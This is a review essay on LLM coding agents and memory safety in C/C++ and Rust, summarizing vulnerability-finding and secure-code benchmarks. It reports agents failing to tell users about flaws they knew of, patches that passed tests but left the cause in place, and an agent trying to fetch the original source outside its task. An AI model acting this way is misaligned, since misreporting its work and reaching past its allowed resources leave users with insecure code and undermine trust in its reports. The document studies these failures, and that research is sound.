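| Model | Safe, all lengths | Faulty, all lengths | Safe, 101–400 lines | Faulty, 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 97.4 | 75.5 |
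| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 86.1 | 96.9 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 92.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 56.9 | 97.4 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8 | 50.2 | 98.5 | 12.5 |

The other seven were DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-8B, two Qwen3-Coder models, Devstral 2 and Ministral 3 8B. All 14 detected a smaller share of the faults in the longer programs.

A model that always answered "safe" would score 100% on safe programs, so a high score on them means little by itself. On the longer programs, Mistral Large 3 nearly always answered "safe". Model size doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-OSS 20B detected 84% of all faults, while Mistral Large 3, with over 30 times as many parameters, detected half.

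Claude Opus 4.7 never raised a false alarm about memory safety. It detected 85.5% of the memory faults overall and 72.5% of those in the longer programs. But the percentages imply that only about ten of the longer programs had memory faults, so the 72.5% is rough. Length is also an imperfect proxy for the whole-program reasoning that Tratt has in mind. Opus 4.7 did worst on faulty programs of 101 to 200 lines (77.7%), so it must have done better on those of 201 to 400 lines, which are still tiny for C programs.

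### Missed cases and excuses

In one run of the test, the 14 models together judged 1,069 faulty programs safe and only 148 safe programs faulty. Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort these errors by cause. In 44% of the missed faults, and 68% of the missed memory faults, the model's analysis left out the input or path that triggers the fault, as when someone checks the growable list with three items but not when it is full.

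In another 27%, the model found the fault and then dismissed it. One program calls `memset` to clear 41 bytes of a 40-byte structure. Devstral 2 identified the mismatch but called it acceptable because the extra byte would still be on the stack, although a bounds checker would reject the write regardless. The model had analyzed the program correctly, but it assessed the write by whether the program would probably crash instead of applying the rule it had been given.

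Some failures did concern what happens between calls. In a very short program, a function calls itself and then continues to a line that reports an error. Ministral 3 8B concluded that the program never reaches that line, overlooking that execution continues after the inner call returns.

Bayer and colleagues then tried to correct this weakness through training. Their tool, Soteria, uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of real inputs and records the conditions and memory contents along each path. It produced about 34,000 usable traces from a million open-source C files. They kept the 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that a fault occurs whatever the input, and trained Qwen3-8B on them for about ten minutes. The table shows the share of faulty programs that this small model detected.

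| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| After training on the traces | 56.7% | 67.3% |

The 17.9-point gain required both the traces and the reasoning mode. Training on the same C files without their traces lowered detection to 40.2%, so the extra C code did not cause the gain. The trained model also got better at detecting data races and infinite loops, which Soteria doesn't check for.

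After ten minutes of training, the model detected 47% of the memory faults, up from 19% but still fewer than half. Its accuracy on safe programs fell from 90.7% to 78.0%, mainly because it more often ran out of output space before reaching a verdict. Such a large gain in detection from so little training suggests that much of the weakness comes from what models have learned so far rather than from a fixed limit.

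### One function at a time

GPT-4 annotated C far better one function at a time than when it received a whole program. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, also worked function by function, but to find faults. Their system, NLForge, starts with the functions that call no others and works up to their callers. For each function, a model writes a summary, mostly in plain English, of what the function allocates, frees and initializes, and what its callers must guarantee, such as "p must not have been previously freed". The model then checks each caller against these summaries without seeing the bodies of the functions that the caller uses. For the growable list, a good summary of `list_append` would record that it may release the old block, which the C signature doesn't show.

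The baseline for comparison was a single prompt containing the whole program. On a group of tasks that includes code from real software such as OpenSSL and Windows drivers, the summaries reduced missed faults from 5 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 35 to 23 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 44 to 9 for a compressed version of Qwen3.5-27B. The weaker models gained most, perhaps because they perform worst on long prompts.

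The summaries also increased Sonnet 4.6's false alarms on programs with linked lists and similar structures, from 110 to 206 out of about 480 safe programs. Li and Song warn that a mistake in one summary can spread to every function that relies on it.

They also ran NLForge on a larger set of 2,786 tasks, about two-thirds of them short artificial examples.

| | Faults missed, of 1,266 | False alarms, of 1,520 | No answer |
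|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 165 | 230 | 0 |
| CPAchecker, a conventional verifier | 0 | 0 | 247 |

Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms much more often than it missed faults, whereas the models that Bayer and colleagues tested mostly missed faults and rarely raised false alarms. The summaries don't fully explain the difference, because Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern when it had the whole program in one prompt. The prompts and the choice of programs probably affect the balance too. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

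### Where a function pointer leads

NLForge skips calls through function pointers that it hasn't resolved. Any part of the program may have set the pointer, so resolving such calls is a good test of whole-program understanding. *ICALL-BENCH* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this one task.

The researchers took 50 real C and C++ programs, including libxml2 and zstd, averaging 941 functions and about 75,000 lines. They compiled each program at two optimization levels and removed the names from the machine code. An agent received this code with a list of its indirect calls and had to name every function that each call could reach. To establish the answers, the researchers fuzzed each program for 24 hours and recorded the calls that happened. They also planted 802 calls whose full set of targets they knew, plus decoy functions that no indirect call reaches. An agent passed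 a program only if it missed no recorded target, added no wrong target at a planted call and named no decoy.

| Model | Programs without a detected error | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81% | $12.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | $12.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 46% | $0.24 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 25% | $0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% | $0.81 |

BinDSA, a leading conventional tool, passed no programs. Yao and colleagues found that all five agents did substantially worse on the half of the programs with more indirect calls. The scores are somewhat too high, because even 24 hours of fuzzing doesn't reveal every target. The agents were reading machine code, though, and the names and types in C source might make the task easier.

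A case from libxml2 shows how agents fail. One call takes its target from a global variable, and a table in the compiled file gives the variable's initial value as `malloc`. Code elsewhere in the program replaces this value with the address of one of the program's own functions before the call. The agents that failed had stopped at the initial value.

Claude Opus 5 solved 11 difficult cases that no other agent did. In one of them, it built a small whole-program analysis that scanned the entire program for places that store a function's address and sorted them by the structure field that receives it. The agent could then look up any call by its field, however far away the assignment was, without keeping the whole program in view.

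Every model did much better with tools. On 50 of the smaller binaries, Yao and colleagues also gave the models the full disassembly as text, without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% of the programs this way and 88% with tools, while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash went from 16% to 74%. Claude Opus 5 passed 48% without tools, but only nine of its 26 failures were wrong answers. In the other 17, the text was too long for the model or the answer was incomplete. Tests in which a model reads code and gives a verdict, such as the one by Bayer and colleagues, may therefore understate what the same model can do as an agent.

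More access didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 72% to 62% when it could use the internet and run the program, partly because it often worked on rebuilding or interpreting source code instead of examining the binary.

### How small errors compound

Success would fall with the number of call sites even if each site were equally easy. If a model judges each site correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then it gets all n sites right with probability

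pⁿ.

| Accuracy per site | 10 sites | 50 sites | 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model that is right at 98% of sites makes at least one mistake in almost two-thirds of programs with 50 sites. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases the share of flawless 50-site programs from 36% to 95%. Very large programs need much higher accuracy. One program in ICALL-BENCH has 7,473 indirect calls, and even a model with 99.99% accuracy per site would have slightly less than an even chance of getting them all right.

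Real errors cluster within programs. Claude Opus 5's 19 failed programs contained 742 wrong call sites, or about 39 per program, which suggests that one misunderstanding often causes many errors. For a given average accuracy, this clustering leaves more programs entirely correct than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. If a model got either every site in a program right or every site wrong, 98% accuracy per site would mean that 98% of programs were flawless, whatever their size.

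The same arithmetic applies to memory safety in C, where one bad access makes a program unsafe. It doesn't apply in the same way to Rust's borrow checker, because the checker enforces fixed rules at every site and has no error rate, apart from compiler bugs.

### Real errors in mature C projects

In 2026, models found many previously unknown errors in C code that experts had examined for years. This suggests that models are better at following memory through a program than the weaker results imply.

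The clearest case for memory errors is radare2, a reverse-engineering tool with over a million lines of code that the ICALL-BENCH agents could also use. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) is its maintainer's account of checking it. He had spent years testing radare2 with static analysis, fuzzing and AddressSanitizer, and earlier in 2026 he had fixed everything that an OpenAI security tool found. In the autumn he submitted the project to an Anthropic scanning service that used the Claude Mythos model. The service returned 372 reports, with AddressSanitizer crash logs and instructions for reproducing the errors. He tested every report and spotted no false positives.

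OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports even more flaws in the Linux kernel. A single run confirmed 948 that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million and also produced patches. The model, GPT-6 Cyber, helped identify 1,724 flaws in all, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing about a third of the 948. The count covers any flaw that allows this takeover, whether or not it is a memory error.

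Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the broadest count. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical and found 90.6% of them valid. These figures cover all languages and all kinds of flaw, so they are less informative about memory errors in C than the radare2 reports are.

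This record suggests that models can reason beyond a single function. But we can't tell what share of the errors they found, because nobody knows how many there were. If a project has thousands of flaws, an agent that misses most of them will still report a long list.

### Finding one fault and showing that none exists

To show that a program is faulty, an agent needs one bad run. To show that it is safe, the agent has to exclude a bad run for every possible input:

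faulty: ∃ run r, Bad(r)  safe: ∀ run r, not Bad(r).

An agent looking for faults can make many wrong guesses and still raise few false alarms if it can test each guess. It can build the program with AddressSanitizer, run the input it suspects, and discard the guess if no error appears. This probably explains much of why Mythos's 372 radare2 reports had no apparent false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which only read the code, raised 354 false alarms, though Mythos is also a stronger model. An agent can't confirm that a program is safe in the same way, because a run without errors proves nothing about other runs.

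A made-up example shows the size of the gap. Suppose a program has 20 memory errors, and an agent has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently. It will find 16 on average, and it is almost certain to find at least one. But its chance of finding all 20 is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

Three independent searches would raise this to about 85%. But repeated searches by one model may miss the same things, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

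SV-COMP's scoring penalizes wrong answers much more than it rewards correct ones. A tool earns one point for correctly reporting a fault and two for correctly declaring a program safe, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for declaring a faulty program safe. On the 2,786 tasks in Li and Song's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores −2,198 under this formula and CPAchecker scores 3,904, even though CPAchecker left 247 tasks unanswered.

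An empty list of findings doesn't prove that code has no vulnerabilities, as curl shows. On August 24, 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reported that Claude Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE had found six more vulnerabilities, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). This is the company's own account of its product, but Stenberg had posted the empty results publicly before AISLE made its discoveries. Similarly, the 372 errors in radare2 came to light after the maintainer had fixed everything from the first AI scan.

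Repairing a flaw is also harder than finding it, because a repair has to cover every path that leads to the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent, serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program does. Both models had a low success rate. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

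## What defects do agents leave in the C and C++ they write?

An agent that is good at finding memory errors in old C may still write new ones. If Tratt is right about where models are weak, the agent's code should fail mostly where its safety depends on other parts of the program. These errors are global, as when a function is safe unless a caller passes null, and one caller does. A local error is contained within one function, such as a write past the end of an array allocated three lines earlier. Researchers who test generated C and C++ rarely sort failures this way, but their choice of tasks often limits which kind can occur.

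### Contest programs

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with human code, but it uses programs that no other code calls. It covers 8,918 single-file C++ programs for 851 programming-contest problems. Human contestants wrote 1,695 of them, and three open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, wrote the other 7,223. These models are small and old by current standards. They also didn't work as agents, because they wrote each program from one prompt and couldn't compile or test it.

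The researchers built every program with AddressSanitizer and a companion tool that reports other undefined operations, then ran it on the problem's public tests. The tools reported a violation in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. Both figures are somewhat low because about a third of the problems had no public tests. Among programs that ran at least one test, the rates were 15.5% and 4.3%.

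Some of that gap reflects how often the programs were wrong, so Mahmud and colleagues fitted a regression that groups programs by problem and adjusts for the share of tests each one passed. The odds of a violation were still 2.15 times as high for generated code as for human code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). If a human program had a 4% chance of a violation, a comparable generated program would have about an 8% chance.

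| Violations per 100 compiled programs | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow or invalid shift | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Access past the end of a heap block | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Other out-of-bounds read | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Use of a null pointer | 0.59 | 0 |
| Use-after-free | 0.06 | 0.06 |

More than half of the violations in generated code are arithmetic errors, which don't themselves access memory. Use-after-free hardly occurs in either group, perhaps because short contest programs seldom free memory. Almost all the violations are local errors, since each program fits on a screen or two and no outside code calls it.

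The result is also less relevant to agents than the headline figures suggest, because 600 of the 614 generated programs with a violation had failed at least one test. An agent that ran the tests would have seen that those programs were wrong and revised them. Among programs that passed every test, the order was reversed, with violations in 1.8% of the generated programs and 3.6% of the human ones. That comparison is biased too, because only 19% of the generated programs passed every test, against 75% of the human ones, and the generated programs that passed were probably solutions to the easier problems.

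A bounded model checker also favoured the generated code. It reached a verdict on 40% of the programs and found a violation in 56.9% of those from models and 60.1% of those from people. With problems grouped as before, the odds for generated code were 0.75 times those for human code. The checker and the sanitizers mostly flagged different programs. Of the programs that ran a test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the checker 1,280, but only 120 were on both lists, an overlap of

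120 / (657 + 1,280 − 120) ≈ 7%.

Two of Gemma's programs show why. One reads a number n and computes n − 1, which overflows if n is the lowest integer the machine can represent. The checker reported this overflow, but no contest would supply that input. The other program counts steps in an ordinary integer, which overflowed on three of the eight tests because the program took more than two billion steps. The checker missed this overflow because it had unrolled each loop only ten times. The limits in a contest problem are like the promises a caller makes to a function. The sanitizers tested the programs on inputs within those limits, while the checker assumed no limits. The sanitizers are therefore the fairer test of a contest program, though the checker would be fairer for a library function that strangers will call.

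Memory leaks are a separate problem from memory-safety errors. *The Reliability Gap* (Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi, 2026) audited 1,195 C programs written by GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The programs were exercises of the sort that students write to learn pointers, dynamic memory and data structures. Most compiled, but many lost their last pointer to a block without freeing it, and others ran forever. The leaks show that a model has failed to track which part of the program should free each block, even in a short exercise.

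### Generated functions and their callers

*Whose fault is it anyway?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2024) tested the situation that worries Tratt, a new function inside a large existing program. The Singapore team removed 102 functions from open-source C projects and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to write them again, five times each. The prompt contained the function's header, a comment on its purpose, and about 100 lines of code on either side.

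One of the functions deletes the record of a network client. The generated version frees two temporary buffers, five fields of the record and finally the record itself. It looks complete, but the record has a sixth field, `cpi_query`, which nothing frees. A reviewer would have to look up the structure's definition to notice. (The human version had freed none of the fields, and the resulting leak had its own vulnerability number, so the model had improved on it.)

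In another project, a generated function copies graphics data from a pointer, `data`. An analysis of the function by itself gives

data ≠ NULL ⇒ safe, data = NULL ⇒ error.

Lin and colleagues call this a latent bug. Many C functions have one, and it does no harm until a caller passes null. Here, the caller frees the data after the first call and sets the pointer to null, as good practice recommends. A loop further up then calls the function again, and this time the function receives null. The static analyser reported the crash in that outer loop, several calls away from both the function that reads through the pointer and the line that set it to null.

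Lin and colleagues built a tool, SILC, that decides which side to change. It applies what they call the dish-washing principle, under which the code that last used the memory successfully is responsible for it. SILC also writes a wrapper around the generated function. For the leak, the wrapper saves the pointer to the sixth field, calls the function and then frees the field. For the null pointer, it returns an error instead of calling the function. The wrappers avoid both failures but don't repair the function.

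Such errors were common. For 53 functions with no known history of vulnerabilities, about four-fifths of the generated versions compiled. Of the versions that compiled, 40% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 34% of GPT-4o's had a bug that the existing program could trigger. Two-thirds of those bugs were leaks and the rest were null pointer errors. GPT-4o added null checks thoroughly, even where none were needed, which is the habit Tratt complains about. This habit may also explain why leaks were more common, since a model can add a null check without information about the callers, but it can't free a field it hasn't been given.

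Of all the experiments on generated C, this one comes closest to measuring global errors, and it found many. But the models had limited context and couldn't open the file that defines the client record, which a current agent would search for. The study is good evidence that a model makes global errors when it lacks the relevant context, but it didn't test models that could search for that context.

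### Repeating what human developers did

Later benchmarks give the agent the whole repository. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) put agents in the position of a developer who was about to introduce a memory error. They began with 4,993 recorded vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and looked for the change that had created each one. A vulnerability qualified only if an input that triggers it crashed the version just after the change but not the version just before. Of these, 254 qualified, and further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects. The repositories average about 555,000 lines, and the human changes touched an average of 1.9 files.

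The agent got the older version and a description of the feature to add, with no mention of security. The researchers compared its work with the human change on the project's own tests, tried the input that triggers the original flaw, and scanned for new problems with Semgrep, a tool that searches for suspicious patterns. The best combination, the agent framework SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 25 of the 105 tasks (23.8%). It solved another 24 with a known or suspected flaw and got the other 56 wrong.

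About half of its correct solutions were therefore flawed, or at least looked flawed. When Chen and colleagues manually checked 120 of the programs Semgrep had flagged, about half were false alarms. But across all the agents, fewer than 5% of solutions failed solely because Semgrep flagged them.

A more important reason not to read these figures as the error rate of agents in C is that every task comes from a place where a human developer made this very mistake. The human score is therefore zero by construction, as it is in the next two benchmarks. All three measure how often an agent avoids a mistake that someone has already made, and ordinary code has far fewer opportunities for such mistakes per line.

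Tasks that span several files could expose global errors, but Chen and colleagues classify failures by type of weakness, not by where the missing fact was. The models are a year old, and most of their failures were failures to complete the task. The commercial agents tested, Claude Code and Codex, wrote working code as often as the best framework or slightly more often, but a smaller share of that code was secure.

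### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The strongest evidence against the view that models lack a grasp of the whole program comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). It turns each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks. In the function task, the agent fills in the function or functions that contained the flaw. In the file task, it rewrites the files that contained the flaw. In the repository task, it rebuilds a large part of the source tree, or all of it if the project is small. The task descriptions specify what the code should do without hinting at security. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether a real attack on it succeeds.

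Six models produced working code for 74 to 91% of the tasks, but most of that code was insecure. Claude Fable 5 did best, with code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. The results varied greatly by type of weakness.

| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 40 | 23.9% |
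| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Server tricked into fetching a forbidden address | 7 | 2.4% |
| Exposure of private information | 8 | 0.7% |

Memory safety comes first. Wu and colleagues explain that memory-safety checks are "local to the code being written, and careful code includes them anyway". By contrast, a function's code does not show which data a stranger is allowed to see.

One of their cases fits this explanation well. The image library libheif can store a picture that is made from other pictures, such as a grid of tiles. To find out how such a picture is encoded, the code follows a reference to the first tile, and repeats this if the tile is itself made from others. Simplified, the task is to write this loop:

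```cpp
while (is_derived(id)) {
    auto refs = references(id);
    if (refs.empty()) break;    // prevents the invalid read
    id = refs[0];
}
```

A malicious file can contain a grid with no tiles, and without the third line the program reads past the end of an empty list. The description deliberately didn't specify how to handle that case. Five of the six models handled it, each differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's code took the first reference without checking that the list had one, as the original vulnerable code did, and crashed on every malicious file. Writing the missing line doesn't require understanding libheif, because the list and the access are next to each other.

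The second finding concerns scope. If models lose track of large programs, their code should get less secure as they write more of it. These are the shares of tasks with working and secure code:

| | Function | File | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines to write | 94 | 480 | 2,480 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
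| GLM-5.3 | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |
| Average | 21.7% | 19.4% | 22.7% |

The share of working programs with a security hole rises from function to repository level for three models and falls for the other three, by almost seven points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although Wu and colleagues describe it as flat or rising for every model. On average, it hardly changes. Writing 26 times as much code did make the models fail more often, with the share of working programs dropping from 93% to 80%.

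### How far the benchmark counts against Tratt

The scope figures combine all seven languages and every type of weakness. Only 29 of the 150 vulnerabilities are in C or C++, and Wu and colleagues don't break down the memory-safety results by scope. The average could stay flat even if the results for C got worse, as long as other results improved.

Scope is also a poor measure of dependence on distant code. An agent that fills in one function must respect assumptions other people made in files it may never open. An agent that rebuilds a whole module writes more code, but it decides for itself which code frees which memory and writes many of the callers, so it has fewer of other people's assumptions to discover. Wu and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that the code around a gap can lead the agent to reproduce the original flaw. If so, the function tasks may be the harder test of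 global correctness, and one might expect a roughly flat line even from a model with Tratt's weakness.

Then there is the number of tasks. The memory-safety group has 24 vulnerabilities, 17 in C, four in C++ and three in Go or JavaScript. With three scopes and six models, that makes 432 attempts, which sounds like a lot, but attempts at the same vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together. The standard error of a rate p from n independent results is

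√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.343, the standard error is 2 percentage points if all 432 attempts are independent and 10 points if only the 24 vulnerabilities are. The true standard error is somewhere between these. With an error of 10 points, the ten-point lead over injection could easily be due to chance, but the lead over private information could not.

Within the group, the results don't follow the order that a simple local-to-global scale would predict:

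| Memory weakness | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 3 | 61.1% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 3 | 44.4% |
| Null pointer | 6 | 32.4% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 6 | 30.6% |
| Integer overflow | 4 | 25.0% |
| Other buffer errors | 2 | 13.9% |

Use-after-free is the classic global error, and the one in the growable list, yet the models avoided it more often than any other error. Of the benchmark's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with Tratt's argument, but it rests on three bugs. Some use-after-free bugs are local, as when a function frees a block and reads it two lines later, and three of that kind would be enough to produce the figure.

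Memory safety may also rank first because the other groups are harder. An agent has little reason to protect private data if the description never mentions it, but any careful programmer would consider ordinary malformed input such as an empty list or an oversized number. Even so, 43% of the memory-safety attempts produced a working program with the vulnerability, while 34% produced a working program that was secure.

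Most of the vulnerabilities and their fixes are public, so a model may have learned either version during training, which could lower or raise its results. The researchers' security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the published code, including its flaw, from memory. An agent that recalled the corrected version would pass without reasoning about memory safety.

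Tratt grants that models write good single functions. If the checks in this benchmark are local, success on them confirms that but is not evidence about the rest of his argument, so critics can't use it against him. A better argument against him is that these were real vulnerabilities that attackers could have used. If a local check would have prevented most of them, global errors may matter less in practice than the growable list suggests. Twenty-four bugs, selected partly because their fixes were large, support that conclusion but can't establish it.

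The researchers ran four of the models again, adding to every task a sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities, and the results are harder for Tratt to explain.

| | Without the reminder | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

On memory safety, the first three reached about 50%. The reminder contains no information about the program, so the models either already had what they needed to write the safer version or could find it. Much of their failure was a matter of priorities. The reminder may have made them read more of the surrounding code, which would mean they can form a usable view of the whole program when they try. Even with the reminder, they still failed about half of the memory-safety tasks. The models also applied what they knew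 inconsistently. In the main test, Claude Fable 5 avoided 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities at all three scopes and another 39 at only one or two.

### Copying the code next door

Priorities also best explain a result from ETH Zurich that does involve distant code, though not in the way Tratt describes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent picks up bad habits from the program it is working on. They chose 20 known memory errors in FFmpeg, Ghostscript, OpenSC, libxml2 and c-blosc2. For each error, they removed the faulty region and gave the agent the same task of writing it again in two copies of the project. The copies differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check.

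Five agents tried each task five times in each copy. An attempt counted as secure if the project built and the input that triggers the original error didn't crash it. In the unsafe surroundings, every agent's share of secure attempts was lower, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell the most, from 91% to 42%.

One of the OpenSC tasks shows how this happens. OpenSC is a set of tools for smart cards, which store data in files with short binary paths. A function in the code for one brand of card, SetCOS, has to build the path of a new file by taking the parent directory's path and adding a two-byte number. The code for another brand, MyEID, already does this. Simplified, it reads:

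```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.len >= MAX_PATH - 2)       /* only in the safe copy */
    return ERROR;
path.bytes[path.len++] = id / 256;  /* high byte of the number */
path.bytes[path.len++] = id % 256;  /* low byte */
```

The path is in an array of fixed size. Suppose it has 16 bytes. If the parent's path takes up 13, the two new bytes go into positions 13 and 14, counting from zero, and everything fits. If the parent's path takes up 15, the second new byte goes into position 16, which is past the end. The check rules this out. (It is slightly too strict, since it also rejects a parent path of 14 bytes, which would just fit.)

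In both of the runs that Sun and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project, found the MyEID function and copied it. In the safe copy of the project, the function included the check, so the model copied that too, writing that it was applying the block "verbatim". The function in the unsafe copy lacked the check, and the resulting program built successfully but crashed on the malicious input.

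The error is local, since the array, its length and the two writes are all in the function, and the missing check takes one line. But it arose because the agent wrote the function differently depending on code in another file. The agent had found the right file but relied on it too much.

Some of that trust is reasonable in C. Function signatures leave out so much that existing code is often the only record of a project's unwritten rules, and newcomers learn them by imitation. If MyEID's code doesn't check the length of the parent's path, a reader could sensibly infer that some earlier step has already limited it. Confirming that means tracing the path back to its source, which is the kind of whole-program reasoning Tratt has in mind. The agent could have avoided that work by adding the check anyway, a defensive habit that Tratt dislikes but that would have prevented a buffer overflow here.

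Examples seem to matter only if they resemble the task. Lin and colleagues noticed in 2024 that GPT wrote safer functions when the prompt contained similar, safe ones. Mahmud and colleagues gave their three models two clean human solutions to unrelated contest problems, and violations fell only from 16.8% to 12.9%, which could be chance. In a test with web applications, Sun and colleagues found that flawed neighbouring code had little effect when its flaws couldn't occur in the new program.

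Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it:

| Extra instruction | Gap between safe and unsafe surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the structure and style of the repository | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

The middle row is worrying because many teams give their agents that instruction. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the surrounding code was safe, but in only 68% of attempts when it was unsafe.

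Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the vulnerable code they had just written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the right one in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another piece of code, which had a similar flaw. They seldom warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

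So in most cases the agents could recognize the problem when asked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they fail because they don't understand the program, and it makes a review seem worthwhile. If 50 of 100 solutions are vulnerable and a review catches 70% of the flaws, 15 vulnerable solutions remain, provided the agent repairs the others properly. That assumption is optimistic, given what Mierczuk and colleagues found about patches. The researchers also asked only agents whose code was faulty, so it is unknown how often the same agents would report a bug in correct code.

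The experiment exaggerates the effect in two ways. For each of the 20 errors, the project contained similar code, which was true of only 253 of the 804 candidates. The researchers also made the similar code clearly safe or clearly unsafe, whereas a real project usually has some of each. Because the agents couldn't do these tasks without the surrounding code, the researchers had no neutral condition and couldn't measure how much of the gap came from bad examples doing harm and how much from good ones helping. In the web applications, where they could remove the neighbouring code altogether, bad examples did harm and good ones helped, but the total gap was only 7.8 points. In half of its attempts at the C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to download the project's original source, but failed because the test machines had no network connection. In normal use, it might have found the corrected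 code or the vulnerable version.

Sun and colleagues tested a single step, but they point out that flaws could accumulate over repeated steps. Once a project accepts a copied flaw, the next agent that searches for an example will find both the original and the copy. In the web applications, five neighbours affected the new code more than one did, for worse when they were insecure and for better when they were secure. A team that repairs its old code before handing the project to agents should therefore get safer new code.

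## Does Rust reduce the defects in practice?

Rust's compiler would have rejected some of the memory errors that agents leave in C, and its run-time checks would have turned many of the others into crashes. Agents might still gain little from Rust if they fill their code with unsafe blocks, make new kinds of mistakes or never get their programs to compile. A direct test would give one model the same tasks in both languages and count the memory errors, but no published comparison seems to do this well enough to settle the question.

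### The same tasks in C and in Rust

The closest attempt is a small test in *If I ask Claude Code to implement the same task …* (2026), a blog post from Classmethod, a company that resells Anthropic's products. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out two tasks in four languages, with a fresh session for each. The tasks were to write a cache that discards the item that has gone unused longest, and a thread pool, which is a fixed group of threads that take jobs from a queue. Each program had to pass 12 tests and a stress test, and the agent could make up to five rounds of repairs.

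| | C | C++ | Rust | Zig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache: rounds of repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thread pool: rounds of repair | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Thread pool: failed builds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each task was run only once, so the differences in the second row mean little. All four thread pools also failed the same test because of a timing mistake in the test. More importantly, the counts cover only failed tests and builds. The post gives no sanitizer results, so a C cache with the same bug as the growable list could have passed.

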